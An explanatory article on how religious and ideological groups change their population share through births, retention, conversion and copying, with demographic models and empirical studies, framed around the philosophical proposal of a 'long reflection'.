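# Ideological groups that grow through fertility, proselytism or copying

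## What population share has to do with a long reflection

Religions, political movements and schools of moral thought can gain members when outsiders come to accept their beliefs, when members have many children and bring most of them up to stay, or when a ruler imposes a faith on people he has conquered. Any of these can raise a group's *population share*, the fraction of a whole population that belongs to it. A group's share can also rise while its size stays the same. A chess club with 20 members makes up a tenth of a school of 200. If 100 pupils who aren't in the club leave the school, the club makes up a fifth of it without having recruited anyone.

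Changes in the population shares of ideological groups bear on the *long reflection*, a proposal in moral philosophy. Under this proposal, humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would spend a long period, perhaps centuries, working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The proposal's advocates hope that good arguments will settle the matter, but over centuries groups also grow and shrink for reasons that have little to do with argument.

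### The proposal

The philosopher Toby Ord popularized the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about human extinction and comparable disasters. The forum post *What is existential security?* quotes his three-phase strategy for humanity. People first reach existential security, where the risk of such a disaster is low and stays low. They then carry out the Long Reflection, and only afterward try to achieve humanity's potential, which for Ord may include settling a large part of the universe.

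*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post, reproduces the passages from Ord's book that state most clearly what the reflection should achieve. Ord wants a final answer to which future is best. This would be the true answer if moral questions have one, and otherwise the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. He allows that reason may be unable to resolve some disputes, in which case he would settle for the best possible conciliation between the remaining views. An endnote discusses deals that would divide the galaxies among different worldviews. He guesses that all this would deserve "centuries (or more)".

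The philosopher William MacAskill, an early promoter of the idea, gives more attention in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to the kind of society that would do the reflecting. He wants cultural and intellectual diversity, fairly free migration, and strong discouragement of lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. He hopes that cultural evolution would then lead the world towards morally better views (main passages quoted in Larks, 2022, *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*). In an earlier interview, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. The economist Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, found proposed lengths ranging from Ord's centuries to millions of years.

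Advocates of the long reflection have recently loosened the idea. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, treats it as one version of "viatopia", his word for a society on course for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like. He adds that the reflection might be short in calendar time if artificial intelligence supplies most of the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* likewise supposes that a few years of AI-assisted thought could accomplish more than a thousand years of human thought. MacAskill still wants collective deliberation to be structured so that better arguments and ideas win out over time.

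### Changing minds and making minds

A view can also gain a larger share of the population without persuading anyone. Imagine a town of 1,000 people, 100 of whom hold some moral view. In one history, they persuade 100 neighbours, so 200 of the 1,000 now hold the view. In another, they persuade nobody but have large families, and their children grow up agreeing with them. Eventually 225 people in a town of 1,125 hold the view, while the other 900 townspeople have only replaced themselves. The share is 20 percent in both histories, so a process that only counts people would give the same result whether the view spread through persuasion or through births.

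Simple arithmetic suggests that a difference in growth could matter over the periods that Ord and MacAskill have in view. If a group starts with 1 percent of the population and its growth factor per thirty-year generation is 1 percent higher than everyone else's, its share will be only 1.1 percent after three centuries but about 22 percent after ten thousand years. If its growth factor were 50 percent higher, its share would reach about 37 percent within three centuries. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody should expect a constant advantage to last for ten thousand years. They do show that a longer reflection, which was meant to allow more time for argument, also allows more time for differences in growth to accumulate.

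Shortening the reflection to a few years would remove most of this effect for human families, but not for *digital minds* (artificial intelligences or human brains emulated on computers). Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that copying could compress centuries of population change into a fraction of a human lifetime.

Initial population shares would matter little if everyone came to agree, so the problem is only as serious as the disagreement that remains. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay that MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, compares people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from a common starting point. That they are still close together is poor evidence that they will be close after a hundred miles. Present moral agreement may be similarly poor evidence of future agreement, because people have so far done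 very little moral reflection. If views do diverge, Ord's fallback is conciliation, which needs a rule for how much each view receives. The obvious candidate is to count how many people hold each view. A companion piece, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, lists several things that could block a good outcome, including the possibility that evolutionary dynamics, rather than deliberate choice, will guide the future.

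If the reflection is to go by the quality of arguments and ignore numbers, somebody has to judge that quality. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of optimism about moral reflection, objected in reply to MacAskill that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Where no judge has everyone's trust, it is tempting to treat the number of people who hold a view as a measure of how strong its arguments are.

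### The channels and their vocabulary

A group's share of the population can rise through births, retention, recruitment, conquest and copying. The mix a group relies on is its *reproductive strategy*, whether or not anyone planned it. For example, a village church that has never sent out a missionary still has a reproductive strategy if its members' grandchildren attend.

The standard measure of births is the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Those rates can change, so if the total fertility rate is 3 this year, women who are now twenty may end up averaging more or fewer than three children.

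*Replacement level* is the fertility rate at which a population without migration keeps its size, about 2.1 where child mortality is low. Two children replace their parents if both grow up and have families of their own, and the extra 0.1 makes up for children who die young and for the slight surplus of boys among newborns. Staying far above or below this level has large effects over time. The total fertility rate of the United States fell below 4 in the late nineteenth century, and Forethought estimates that the country would now have over a billion people if that had never happened.

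A birth adds a believer to a group only if the child takes up the belief and keeps it. *Retention* is the fraction of people raised in a group who still belong to it as adults. If three of four siblings raised Methodist are still Methodists at forty, retention in that family is 75 percent. *Switching* is any change between the religion, or lack of one, in which a person grew up and the one they hold as an adult, so it includes leaving religion as well as conversion. The fourth sibling has switched whether she became a Catholic when she married or stopped believing anything in particular.

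In *vertical transmission*, a belief passes from parent to child, as when a father teaches his daughter to say grace before meals. In *horizontal transmission*, it passes between people who are not parent and child, as when a student goes to a prayer meeting because her flatmate asked her to. Making minds adds adherents mostly through vertical transmission, while recruitment works mostly through horizontal transmission.

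Retention makes the correspondence rough. A daughter who hears the case against her parents' faith at university, thinks it over for a year and decides to stay has arguably made up her mind as much as any convert has. Her brother may have stayed out of habit, or because he would lose his friends if he left. Both appear in the figures as retained. Unlike a headcount, surveys that record adults' childhood religion can separate those who switched from those who stayed, but they do not by themselves show why anyone stayed. Copying avoids this complication, at least at first, because a copy of an adult digital mind starts with the original's convictions.

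Changes of mind are also a mixed category, since people change their views under pressure as well as through persuasion. Forethought gives several examples, including the long history of religious conversion by conquest. Another is the Mormon Church, for which polygamy was once a defining practice. The United States government pressed the Church hard to give it up, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely, but federal pressure played a large part in starting that disapproval. So even a complete record of who switched and who stayed would not show how much the arguments had influenced them.

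### Who grows, who gains influence, and who should

Discussions of this subject often mix three questions that need different kinds of evidence. Demographers and historians can use censuses, surveys and parish registers to answer the question of which groups grow, at least for the past.

Growth often brings a group influence, but whether it does depends on politics and institutions. MacAskill evidently assumes that it does, since he suggests that a long reflection might need rules to stop any single country from becoming too populous, because one culture could come to dominate the others economically or militarily. But numbers are neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. *Reading List Preview* discusses Ord's comparison with the Renaissance, which people remember for the work of artists and scholars although most people alive at the time had no part in it. A group can also double in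 size without gaining much electoral influence if most of its members are still too young to vote.

Whether growth *should* bring influence is a moral question. In 2018 MacAskill mentioned one scheme that would tie influence directly to numbers, which was to divide the universe equally among the ten billion or so people alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade. He thought the result would be pretty good but perhaps not the best available, because if there is a correct moral view, many people might miss it. The timing of the division would matter a great deal. Dividing at the start of the reflection would prevent later births from enlarging any group's share, while dividing at the end would give every group centuries to raise its numbers and a motive to do so.

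The suggested limit on populous countries raises the same issue. MacAskill likens it to antitrust law, which keeps one company from dominating a market. Larks answers that antitrust law forbids only certain unfair ways of getting a monopoly, and allows a firm to earn one by making a better product. A faithful analogy would thus forbid gaining population through slavery but allow growth through immigration or ordinary procreation. The disagreement is over whether having children is a fair way to gain power over a common decision. Equal votes become even harder to defend once a group can multiply its members at will.

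Giving less weight to numbers also has drawbacks. *Reading List Preview* warns that participants who have reflected for a long time may conclude that anyone who still disagrees has simply not reflected enough. They could then lose sympathy for such people's views, and so fall short of full sympathy with the people themselves. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, similarly argues that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views too, and he sees little sign of this in MacAskill's praise of open-minded exploration. Some of the groups that grow fastest by birth have no wish to explore, and they will see a process that leaves them out as rule by philosophers.

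### Growth as evidence

Fast growth alone is not evidence for or against a group's beliefs. It could support them only if groups with true beliefs tended to grow faster than groups with false ones, and there is little reason to expect this where growth comes from births. How many children a couple has depends on such things as the age at which they marry, their access to contraception and what their neighbours expect of them. Spreading through large families does not show that a creed is false either. It explains how members came to hold the creed, and most people also got many of their true beliefs from their parents.

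MacAskill likewise argues that a society's higher fertility or faster economic growth does not imply moral superiority. He thinks migration is more informative, because people who leave one society for another provide at least some evidence that the new one is better for them. Larks shows how births can distort this evidence too. Suppose that one society raises many children, while a slightly happier neighbour raises none and maintains its population by taking in the first one's emigrants. Judging by migration, the childless society would seem better, though it could not exist without the other.

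Larks thinks that competition keeps beliefs accurate, since a group that badly misunderstands the world will eventually fail to feed or defend itself. This is right for practical beliefs. A village that boils its drinking water will lose fewer children to disease, so its growth is some evidence that it is right about water. But it is hardly evidence about the afterlife or about which future is best, and these are the kinds of belief a long reflection would have to examine.

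Growth may still matter morally in another way. Total utilitarians hold that a world is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so they can regard the shrinking of families over the past two centuries as an enormous loss. Forethought illustrates this with the missing American billion. On this view, a fast-growing group may be doing good simply by adding happy people to the world, but that would not be a reason to believe what the group teaches.

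## How births, retention and conversion combine into a group's share

A group's share of the population can fall despite large families if too many children leave, or despite keeping nearly all its children if it has few of them. A small model shows how births and retention can compensate for each other, and how much recruitment can add.

### Births and leavers

A society consists of a group, H, and everyone else, M. R_H is the number of children per adult in H who live to adulthood. Each child counts as half for each parent, so if each couple in H has six grown children, R_H is 3. R_M is the corresponding number for M, and r is the group's retention. For now, everyone who leaves H joins M, and nobody joins H from outside.

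After one generation, H has r·R_H adults for every adult it had before. The rest has R_M adults for each of its own, plus (1 − r)·R_H for each adult in H, because it takes in the leavers. Dividing one total by the other gives the new ratio of the two:

next H/M = r·R_H·(H/M) / ((1 − r)·R_H·(H/M) + R_M)

While H is tiny, its leavers add little to the rest of society, so the denominator is close to R_M and the ratio is multiplied by about r·R_H / R_M each generation. H therefore gains share if r·R_H exceeds R_M. With 3 grown children per adult, against 0.8 in the rest of society, H could lose 73 percent of its children and still gain share.

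As H grows, its leavers become a larger part of the rest. H's share stops rising when the bottom of the fraction equals r·R_H, since the ratio then repeats itself. Solving for H/M and turning the ratio into a share of the whole population gives:

long-run share = (r·R_H − R_M) / (R_H − R_M)

This share can never exceed r, however many children the group has. Suppose that R_H is 3, r is 0.85 and R_M is 0.8. The long-run share is then about 80 percent. Raising R_H to 4 would add less than two points, while raising retention to 0.95 would bring the share to 93 percent. Starting from 100 members in a population of 10,000, the first few generations look like this:

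| Generation | Adults in H | Adults in the rest | Share of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 | 255 | 7,965 | 3% |
| 2 | 650 | 6,487 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,658 | 5,482 | 23% |
| 4 | 4,228 | 5,132 | 45% |
| 5 | 10,782 | 6,008 | 64% |
| 6 | 27,494 | 9,658 | 74% |

H's share passes half in the fifth generation. The rest of society also starts growing again in that generation, because more and more of its new adults grew up in H and left. Its own members still have too few children to replace themselves. Once the shares stop changing, more than two thirds of each new generation outside H will have grown up in H.

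When family sizes differ less, retention decides whether the group lasts. Let R_H be 1.2, or 2.4 grown children per couple, and keep R_M at 0.8. If the group retains 80 percent of its children, r·R_H is 0.96 and its share levels off at 40 percent. If it retains 65 percent, r·R_H is 0.78, just under the threshold of 0.8, and the group dwindles. To persist, it must retain more than two thirds of its children. Both changes are slow. Starting from a 1 percent share, a group that retains 80 percent needs about twenty generations, or six centuries, to reach 20 percent, and one that retains 65 percent still has 0.7 percent after ten generations.

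A group can also gain share while shrinking. At 0.96 new members for each old one, the first group loses more than half its members during those six centuries, and its share rises only because everyone else declines faster. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, used a model of this form to argue against the popular claim that high-fertility groups must eventually make the world's population grow again. If r·R_H stays below 1 and the rest of society is below replacement, the whole population declines even as the high-fertility group's share grows. Growth in share depends on whether r·R_H exceeds R_M, and growth in numbers depends on whether it exceeds 1.

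### Adding converts

If a fixed fraction of the children raised outside H join it when they grow up, the threshold disappears, because H gains recruits in every generation however small it has become. The group with 65 percent retention, which dwindled without recruits, settles at 16 percent of the population if 2 percent of outsiders' children join. The same inflow raises the group with 80 percent retention only from 40 to about 45 percent, so modest recruitment matters most to groups that births and retention alone would not sustain.

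Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which people move in both directions between a high-fertility and a low-fertility group, and the total population still declines. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, and low-fertility women have 0.33. Four fifths of the high-fertility women's daughters follow their mothers, and a quarter of the low-fertility women's daughters switch to the high-fertility group. At these rates, the high-fertility group ends up with about three quarters of the population, but the total falls by a little over 1 percent each generation.

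A fixed inflow is unrealistic for a very small group. A sect of a dozen people couldn't meet enough people to convert 2 percent of the young in a country of fifty million. If people convert only through contact with members, the number of converts depends on both how many members there are and how many outsiders are left. While the group is small, converts work like extra births, and the threshold returns in a new form: r·R_H plus the number of converts each member makes in a generation must exceed R_M. The group at 0.78 needs slightly more than one convert per fifty members to exceed this threshold. As outsiders become scarce, each member finds fewer people to convert.

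Several authors have modelled recruitment with the mathematics of epidemics. Hayward (1999), in *Mathematical Modeling of Church Growth*, assumed that only some members, the enthusiasts, recruit, and only for a limited time before becoming ordinary churchgoers. Growth can then be very fast, but it always ends. In such models, the outcome depends largely on whether an enthusiast produces at least one new enthusiast before losing interest. This threshold is less strict in *A deterministic model for church growth with internal revival*, where lapsed enthusiasts can regain their enthusiasm, so a church can survive even if its enthusiasts fail to replace themselves.

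Taskin and Lazebnik (2026), in *An Epidemiological Modeling Take on Religion Dynamics*, treat religions as competing strains of an infection. Believers can become missionaries or priests, but only missionaries make converts, both from rival faiths and from people with no religion. In simulations, modest changes in how well missionaries recruit, or how long they stay, could change which religions prevailed in the long run. A simplified version fits historical membership figures, but only if the rates of joining and leaving shift over time. Those shifts make the good fit weaker evidence for the mechanism, and they are a reason not to project today's rates centuries ahead.

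### A forecast that religion will disappear

The best-known attempt to fit a contact model to religious data leaves out births. *A mathematical model of social group competition* (Abrams, Yaple and Wiener, 2010) divides society into people with a religion and people without one. In the model, a group is more attractive when it is larger, since people tend to conform, and when its perceived utility is higher. Perceived utility is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything people think they get from belonging, from business contacts to spiritual agreement.

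Let x be the unaffiliated share and u the perceived utility of being unaffiliated, with 1 − u left for religion. A religious person's chance of leaving religion in a short period is c·x^a·u. The constant c sets the speed, and a sets how strongly size attracts. An unaffiliated person's chance of joining a religion has the same form, with religion's share and utility in place of x and u. If a is 1, the two flows combine into a simple rule:

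rate of change of x = c·x·(1 − x)·(2u − 1)

This is logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and flattens near its limit. The unaffiliated share rises until nobody is religious if u is above one half, and falls to zero if u is below one half. The starting shares affect only how long this takes.

Abrams and colleagues fitted the equation to 85 series of census figures, each with at least five data points, from regions of nine countries: Australia, Austria, Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland. They used the same c and a everywhere and let u and the starting share vary by place. The curves followed the data well. The fitted u was 0.56 for the Netherlands and 0.70 for the Swiss canton of Schwyz. With c at about 0.2 a year, the Dutch value means the ratio of unaffiliated to religious people doubles roughly every 29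 years. Abrams and colleagues used the fitted model to forecast that nearly 70 percent of the Dutch would be unaffiliated by mid-century.

They also tested whether religious people could persist by keeping to themselves. In simulations of 500 people in two cliques, with links between the cliques a hundred times rarer than links within them, the more useful group still took over, though separation delayed it. But the simulations didn't include births. A real enclave can lose members to the outside every year and replace them through births, as H does in the two-group model.

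The long-run forecast is much weaker than the fit. Nobody measured perceived utility independently, so a u above one half mostly reflects the fact that the unaffiliated share was rising. The fitted value also absorbs differences in family size, retention and migration, because the equation has no separate terms for them. The prediction of extinction depends on a being at least 1. If a is slightly lower, a small religious group can survive indefinitely. With a at 0.9 and u at the Dutch value of 0.56, religion would level off at about 8 percent. Abrams and colleagues chose 1 partly for simplicity. A broad range of values around 1 fitted about equally well, so their data could not rule out survival.

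A reply, *An improved mathematical model of social group competition* (2011), let perceived utility depend on a group's size. The revised model also fit the available data well, but its forecast differed qualitatively from the original model's.

### Parents and other people

In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman adapted the mathematics of heredity to beliefs and customs that people learn. They included vertical transmission from parents, *oblique transmission*, in which a child learns from other adults of the parents' generation, such as a teacher or a priest, and transmission between people of the same age.

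Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, set out the simplest version. There are two traits, A and B, and every parent has one child. A parent with trait A passes it on directly with probability d_A. If that fails, the child copies an adult picked at random, who has trait A with a probability equal to A's share of the population, q. Retention is therefore not a fixed number:

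retention of A = d_A + (1 − d_A)·q

If d_A is 0.6, the group keeps 62 percent of its children when it makes up 5 percent of society and 92 percent when it makes up 80 percent, even though parents are equally good at passing on their beliefs in both cases. Higher retention in surveys of a majority religion may therefore be due to the religion's size.

The share of A then changes at the rate q·(1 − q)·(d_A − d_B). If the two probabilities are fixed and unequal, the trait that parents pass on more reliably takes over completely. This equation has the same form as the one Abrams and colleagues fitted to the census data. An S-shaped rise in the unaffiliated share could therefore come from adults who find religion less useful or from religious parents who are worse than secular ones at passing on their views, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

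In Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's version, differences in family size also lead to a complete takeover if parents in both groups are equally good at transmission. A child who doesn't follow her parents copies a random adult, who probably belongs to H once most adults do. In the two-group model, H stopped at 80 percent because everyone who left it joined the rest. That assumption suits a sect whose leavers seldom return, while random copying suits a town where lukewarm parents have pious neighbours.

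### Why minorities may persist

Many small cultures have lasted for centuries, even though fixed probabilities imply that one culture always wins. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, offered an explanation based on parents' preferences. Parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own values, so they want their children to share those values. Teaching values takes time and effort, which parents in the majority can save because a child who copies a stranger will probably pick up the majority's values anyway. Parents in a small minority can't rely on this, so they have more reason to teach their values themselves.

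In the simplest case of Bisin and Verdier's model, parents choose a probability of passing on their trait directly that equals the share of people without the trait multiplied by how much they mind having a child without it. This second quantity is called cultural intolerance. Suppose it is 0.6 for A parents and 0.2 for B parents. When A is 10 percent of the population, A parents transmit directly with probability 0.54 and B parents with probability 0.02, so A grows. When A is 95 percent, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.19, so A shrinks. Both are 0.15 when A is 75 percent, and A's share stops changing. In general, A's share settles at A's intolerance divided by the sum of the two intolerances, almost regardless of where it began.

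Bisin and Verdier show that if one group has more children for reasons outside their model, its stable share rises but both traits survive. If the two groups are equally intolerant, and one raises 1.2 children to adulthood per adult while the other raises 0.8, their equations give the first group a stable share of 60 percent. When parents choose their family size, those in the majority have a reason to have more children, because they can expect more of them to turn out as they hope. This pushes society towards a single culture if parents don't also adjust their effort to pass on their trait, but at least one stable mixture remains when they choose both.

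The result depends on minority parents being able to make up for the lack of outside support. Bisin and Verdier also model a case they call "It takes a village to raise a child", in which direct teaching succeeds only if the first person the child meets outside the family shares the parents' trait. Small groups then struggle to pass on their trait, and if both groups are equally intolerant, the one that starts with a majority takes over. Parents can improve their chances by choosing a neighbourhood or school where most of the people their child meets share the trait.

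A culture can survive even if most of the children born into it leave. In the example with intolerances of 0.6 and 0.2, B keeps a quarter of the population, but only about 36 percent of B's children stay in it. A steady flow of children from A families replaces the rest. A community that takes no converts could not last under the same conditions. The paper is purely theoretical, so it shows that extra effort by minorities could preserve several cultures, but not how often it does.

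With more than two groups, intolerance can also make a centrist group disappear. The later review by Bisin and Verdier describes a model by Wu and Zhang (2022) with left, right and centrist traits. If people at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they mind the centre, they put so much more effort into passing their trait on to their children that centrists eventually die out, even if nobody finds centrist arguments weak.

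### What fixed rates leave out

Most of these models give each child one parent, which hides mixed marriages. If a Quaker marries a Methodist and they have as many children as a couple who are both Quakers, the Quakers break even when half of the children are raised as Quakers. Mixed marriages matter most to small groups. In a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, 99 of every 100 members would marry outsiders if people paired off at random, so its effective retention depends heavily on whom its members marry and how they bring up the children.

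Counting whole generations also hides differences in age. In the table above, H has 23 percent of the adults in the third generation, but 53 percent of the children growing up then live in H families. The change would be visible in schools decades before it was visible in elections. Growth over a fixed period depends on the length of a generation too. If a group's ratio to the rest of the population rises by a fifth per generation, that ratio grows about sixfold in 300 years if generations last 30 years, and about ninefold if they last 25.

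Migration can change which group gains share, even if no one changes their beliefs or family size. The group with r·R_H of 0.78 was losing share to the rest of society, which had a rate of 0.80. If 5 percent of the rest of society emigrated in each generation, its effective rate would fall to 0.76, and the group would start to gain share.

Births and switching may also depend on each other. *Religion and Fertility*, a study of Finnish population registers, found that people who changed religion between ages 15 and 45 accounted for part of the difference in family size between religious groups. Multiplying a group's birth rate by its retention assumes that everyone in it has the same chance of leaving, so it can give the wrong answer.

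Most importantly, the rates change over time. Arenberg and colleagues report that completed family size fell by about a fifth between American women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among religious and non-religious women alike. An equal percentage fall in both groups doesn't change the threshold for gaining share, which depends only on the ratio of R_H to R_M, but it can cause a group that was growing in number to shrink. If large families shrink by a greater percentage than small ones, the threshold changes too. The stable long-run shares also depend on constant rates. The economist David Lam pointed out in 1993 that the population in an earlier model, despite unequal birth rates, converged on a fixed composition because the chances of moving between groups were held constant.

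## What has driven measured religious change

The formulas for births, retention and conversion use known rates to calculate a group's future share of the population. Demographers who study real religions usually work in reverse, starting from a known rise or fall in a religion's share and working out how much each cause contributed.

Those formulas leave out one cause, age structure, which affects how many births and deaths a group has. Two villages might each have 100 women, with every woman having two children over her life. If most women in the first village are in their twenties and most in the second are past fifty, the first will have more births and fewer deaths over the next decade.

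To divide a change among its causes, a demographer builds a model that reproduces the change from all the measured rates, then runs it again with some of the differences between groups removed. If a church's share falls by 20 points in the full model, and by 15 points when birth rates are the only difference left, birth rates account for three quarters of the fall. The other causes may not add up to exactly one quarter, because births and conversions affect each other. If a couple converts and raises four children in the new faith, the children are counted as births, but the church would not have gained them without the conversion. *Demographic Imperatives and Religious Markets*, a paper on the growth of religious groups, examines this interaction.

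### American Protestants

The best-known study of this kind concerns the decline of the mainline Protestant churches in the United States, chiefly the Methodists, Lutherans, Presbyterians and Episcopalians. These churches had over 60 percent of American Protestants in the 1950s and only about 40 percent in the 1990s. The rest belonged to conservative churches such as the Southern Baptists and the Assemblies of God. Most writers assumed that people were leaving mainline churches for conservative ones, and argued about why.

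Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001), in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States*, pointed out that such conversions were only one of five possible causes. The other four were that conservative women might be having more children, fewer people might be moving from conservative churches to mainline ones, mainline members might be leaving Protestantism faster, and conservative churches might be recruiting more people from outside Protestantism.

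Hout and colleagues mainly used data from the General Social Survey, a regular survey of a national sample of American adults, for the years 1974 to 1998. Respondents report which denomination they grew up in and which they belong to now. Hout and colleagues compared people born in different years between 1900 and 1973. They left out anyone under 25, because young adults' affiliations are still changing, and anyone 75 or over, because people who survive to that age may not be typical of their generation.

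Hout and colleagues' model starts with the people who grew up in each kind of church, adds those who joined as adults and subtracts those who left. It then calculates the size of the next generation from the number of births per woman, the proportion of babies who are girls and the chance that a woman lives to the average age of motherhood. The model also includes the age at which women have children. The researchers first ran it with everything included, then with no switching, so that only births could change the churches' shares. They also removed the differences in fertility and let people switch only from mainline to conservative churches, then only in the other direction. A last version combined every kind of switching, including movement into and out of Protestantism.

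Higher fertility and earlier childbearing among conservative women explained 76 percent of the mainline decline for people born between 1903 and 1973. Conversions from mainline to conservative churches explained none of it, because they had not become more common. Most of the remainder came from a drop in conversions from conservative to mainline churches. A recent rise in people giving up organized religion, which was greater among those raised in mainline churches, added a few percentage points to the decline.

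Differences in birth rates alone could greatly change the relative sizes of churches. Among women born early in the twentieth century, those in conservative churches had nearly one more child on average than those in mainline churches. Suppose that 60 of every 100 Protestant women are mainline and have 2.5 children each on average, while the other 40 have 3.5. The mainline women then have 150 children and the others have 140, so the mainline share falls from 60 to 52 percent in one generation without anyone changing church.

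The difference in family size later shrank, and it was small among the women who had most recently finished having children. Much of the conservative churches' strength in the 1990s therefore came from births decades earlier.

Hout and colleagues had no data on death rates by denomination, so they assumed that women in both kinds of church had the same chance of dying at each age, though they suspected that conservatives died younger. They also did not try to determine why people switch, so their study doesn't show whether strict churches are better at keeping members. The 76 percent figure covers only the balance between two kinds of Protestant. Protestants as a whole fell from 63 percent of American adults in the early 1970s to 54 percent in the late 1990s. During the 1990s, according to *Explaining the Rise of Americans with No Religious Preference*, the proportion of adults with no religion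 doubled from 7 to 14 percent. Births during that decade can't have contributed to this rise, since none of the children were adults yet.

### The world from 2010 to 2020

Switching mattered much more in the largest recent study of religious change. *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) used more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and other sources to estimate religious affiliation in 201 countries and territories. The number of Christians rose by about 122 million to 2.3 billion, but their share of the world's population fell by 1.8 percentage points to 28.8 percent (Christian Today, *Christian share of global population shrinks despite remaining largest religious group*). The number of Muslims rose by 347 million, and their share rose by 1.8 points to 25.6 percent. The share of people with no religion rose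 from 23.3 to 24.2 percent (Evangelical Focus, *A world with more Muslims and 'nones'*).

| Group | Children per woman, 2010–15 | Left, per 100 raised in the group | Joined, per 100 raised in the group | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3.1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 |
| Christians | 2.7 | 17.1 | 5.5 | −11.6 |
| Unaffiliated | 1.7 | 7.5 | 24.2 | +16.7 |
| Buddhists | 1.6 | 22.1 | 12.3 | −9.8 |

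Christians had one more child per woman than the religiously unaffiliated and were younger on average, yet their share of the population fell. The Pew Research Center attributes this to the large number of people, mostly Christians, who left religion altogether. Demographic forecasts from earlier in the decade had shown the unaffiliated share falling.

If the birth and switching rates in the table lasted for a generation and equal proportions of children survived, Christians would gain on the unaffiliated. Switching would reduce the 2.7 children per Christian woman by 11.6 percent, to about 2.4, and raise the 1.7 children per unaffiliated woman to about 2.0. One likely reason Christians did not gain is that the birth rates describe children who were still at primary school in 2020, while the switching rates describe adults who grew up over several earlier decades. Departures during the 2010s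 may also have been faster than the average over those adults' lives.

Muslim growth came almost entirely from births and a young population. In 2010, 35 percent of Muslims were under 15, compared with 19 percent of the unaffiliated, and only 13 percent were 50 or older. These advantages outweighed a shorter life expectancy, which was 67 years for Muslims and 76 for the unaffiliated. An older population slowed growth among Jews, a third of whom were 50 or older in 2010. They had about as many children as the world average but grew more slowly than the world's population.

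Migration can change a religion's share of a country's population, though not of the world's. Syrian refugees helped raise the Muslim share of Lebanon's population by 5 points, from 62 percent. In Oman, which recruits many foreign workers, the share of non-Muslims rose by 8 points to 19 percent. Europe's Muslim population grew by 6.2 million, including an estimated 3.5 million people born outside Europe.

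### Gaps in the global figures

The switching rates come from adults aged 18 to 54. The Pew Research Center chose this range to focus on recent decades, since people who change religion mostly do so when young. But the surveys did not ask when people switched, so they don't show how much switching took place between 2010 and 2020. The rates also count only moves between broad categories. A Methodist who becomes a Southern Baptist is still counted as a Christian, so the moves between churches that Hout and colleagues studied would not appear.

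Pew had survey data on switching for 117 countries and territories, which are home to 92 percent of the world's adults in that age range. For the other 84, it assumed that nobody switched. This assumption affects the figures for Muslims most, because 18 percent of them live in places without data, including Saudi Arabia, where leaving Islam is illegal. The effect on the world figure is probably modest. If 5 percent of the people raised Muslim in those places had left, the share of people raised Muslim worldwide who had left would rise from about 1 percent to about 2 percent.

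Concealment could be a larger problem, because people may not admit to having left a religion where leaving is dangerous. Iran's census counts more than 99 percent of the population as Muslim, but anonymous online surveys by the research group GAMAAN found that a considerable share of Iranians do not consider themselves Muslim. Pew did not use those surveys, partly because they relied on volunteers rather than a random sample and no other organization had reproduced their results. Kaufmann and Skirbekk, who study the demography of religion, note that legal restrictions and social pressure make it much harder to change religion in many countries. Low rates of switching in those countries are therefore weak evidence that people are content with what their parents taught them.

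Data on religious switching also miss parents who don't pass their religion on. If a Catholic mother brings up her son without any religion and he stays that way, he has never switched, although the family has gone from Catholic to unaffiliated in one generation. Pew says there is little international data on how often this happens. Where it had no direct information about children, it assumed they shared their mother's religion, so it would count this boy as a Christian until he was old enough to answer a survey himself.

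Religious upbringing appears to be changing in the United States. In a May 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 63 percent of parents with grown children said their children had attended services at least monthly while growing up, compared with 43 percent of parents who were still raising children under 18. Both groups were about equally likely to say they often talked with their children about religion.

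### What parents pass on

Voas and Crockett (2005), in *Religion in Britain*, used two long-running British surveys to compare parents with their children. They concluded that only about half of parental religiosity passes to the next generation, while parents without religion almost always pass on their lack of religion. Belief was declining as fast as churchgoing and religious identity, which is evidence against the popular idea that the British were keeping their faith and merely staying away from church. The Conversation's *Hard evidence* puts the odds that two religious parents pass on their religion at roughly 50/50.

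The sociologist David Voas describes this as a half-life of one generation. *A lost generation* (Voas 2018) reports that nearly three quarters of British people aged 75 and over identified as Christian in surveys from 2015 and 2016, compared with a quarter of those aged 18 to 24. The two groups are about two generations apart, and halving 75 percent twice gives 19 percent, so the rule is roughly right. About as many adults joined a church as left one. Voas thinks the decline is partly because parents don't try very hard to pass on their religion. Only 36 percent of people who called religion very important in their lives listed faith among the qualities that children should learn at home.

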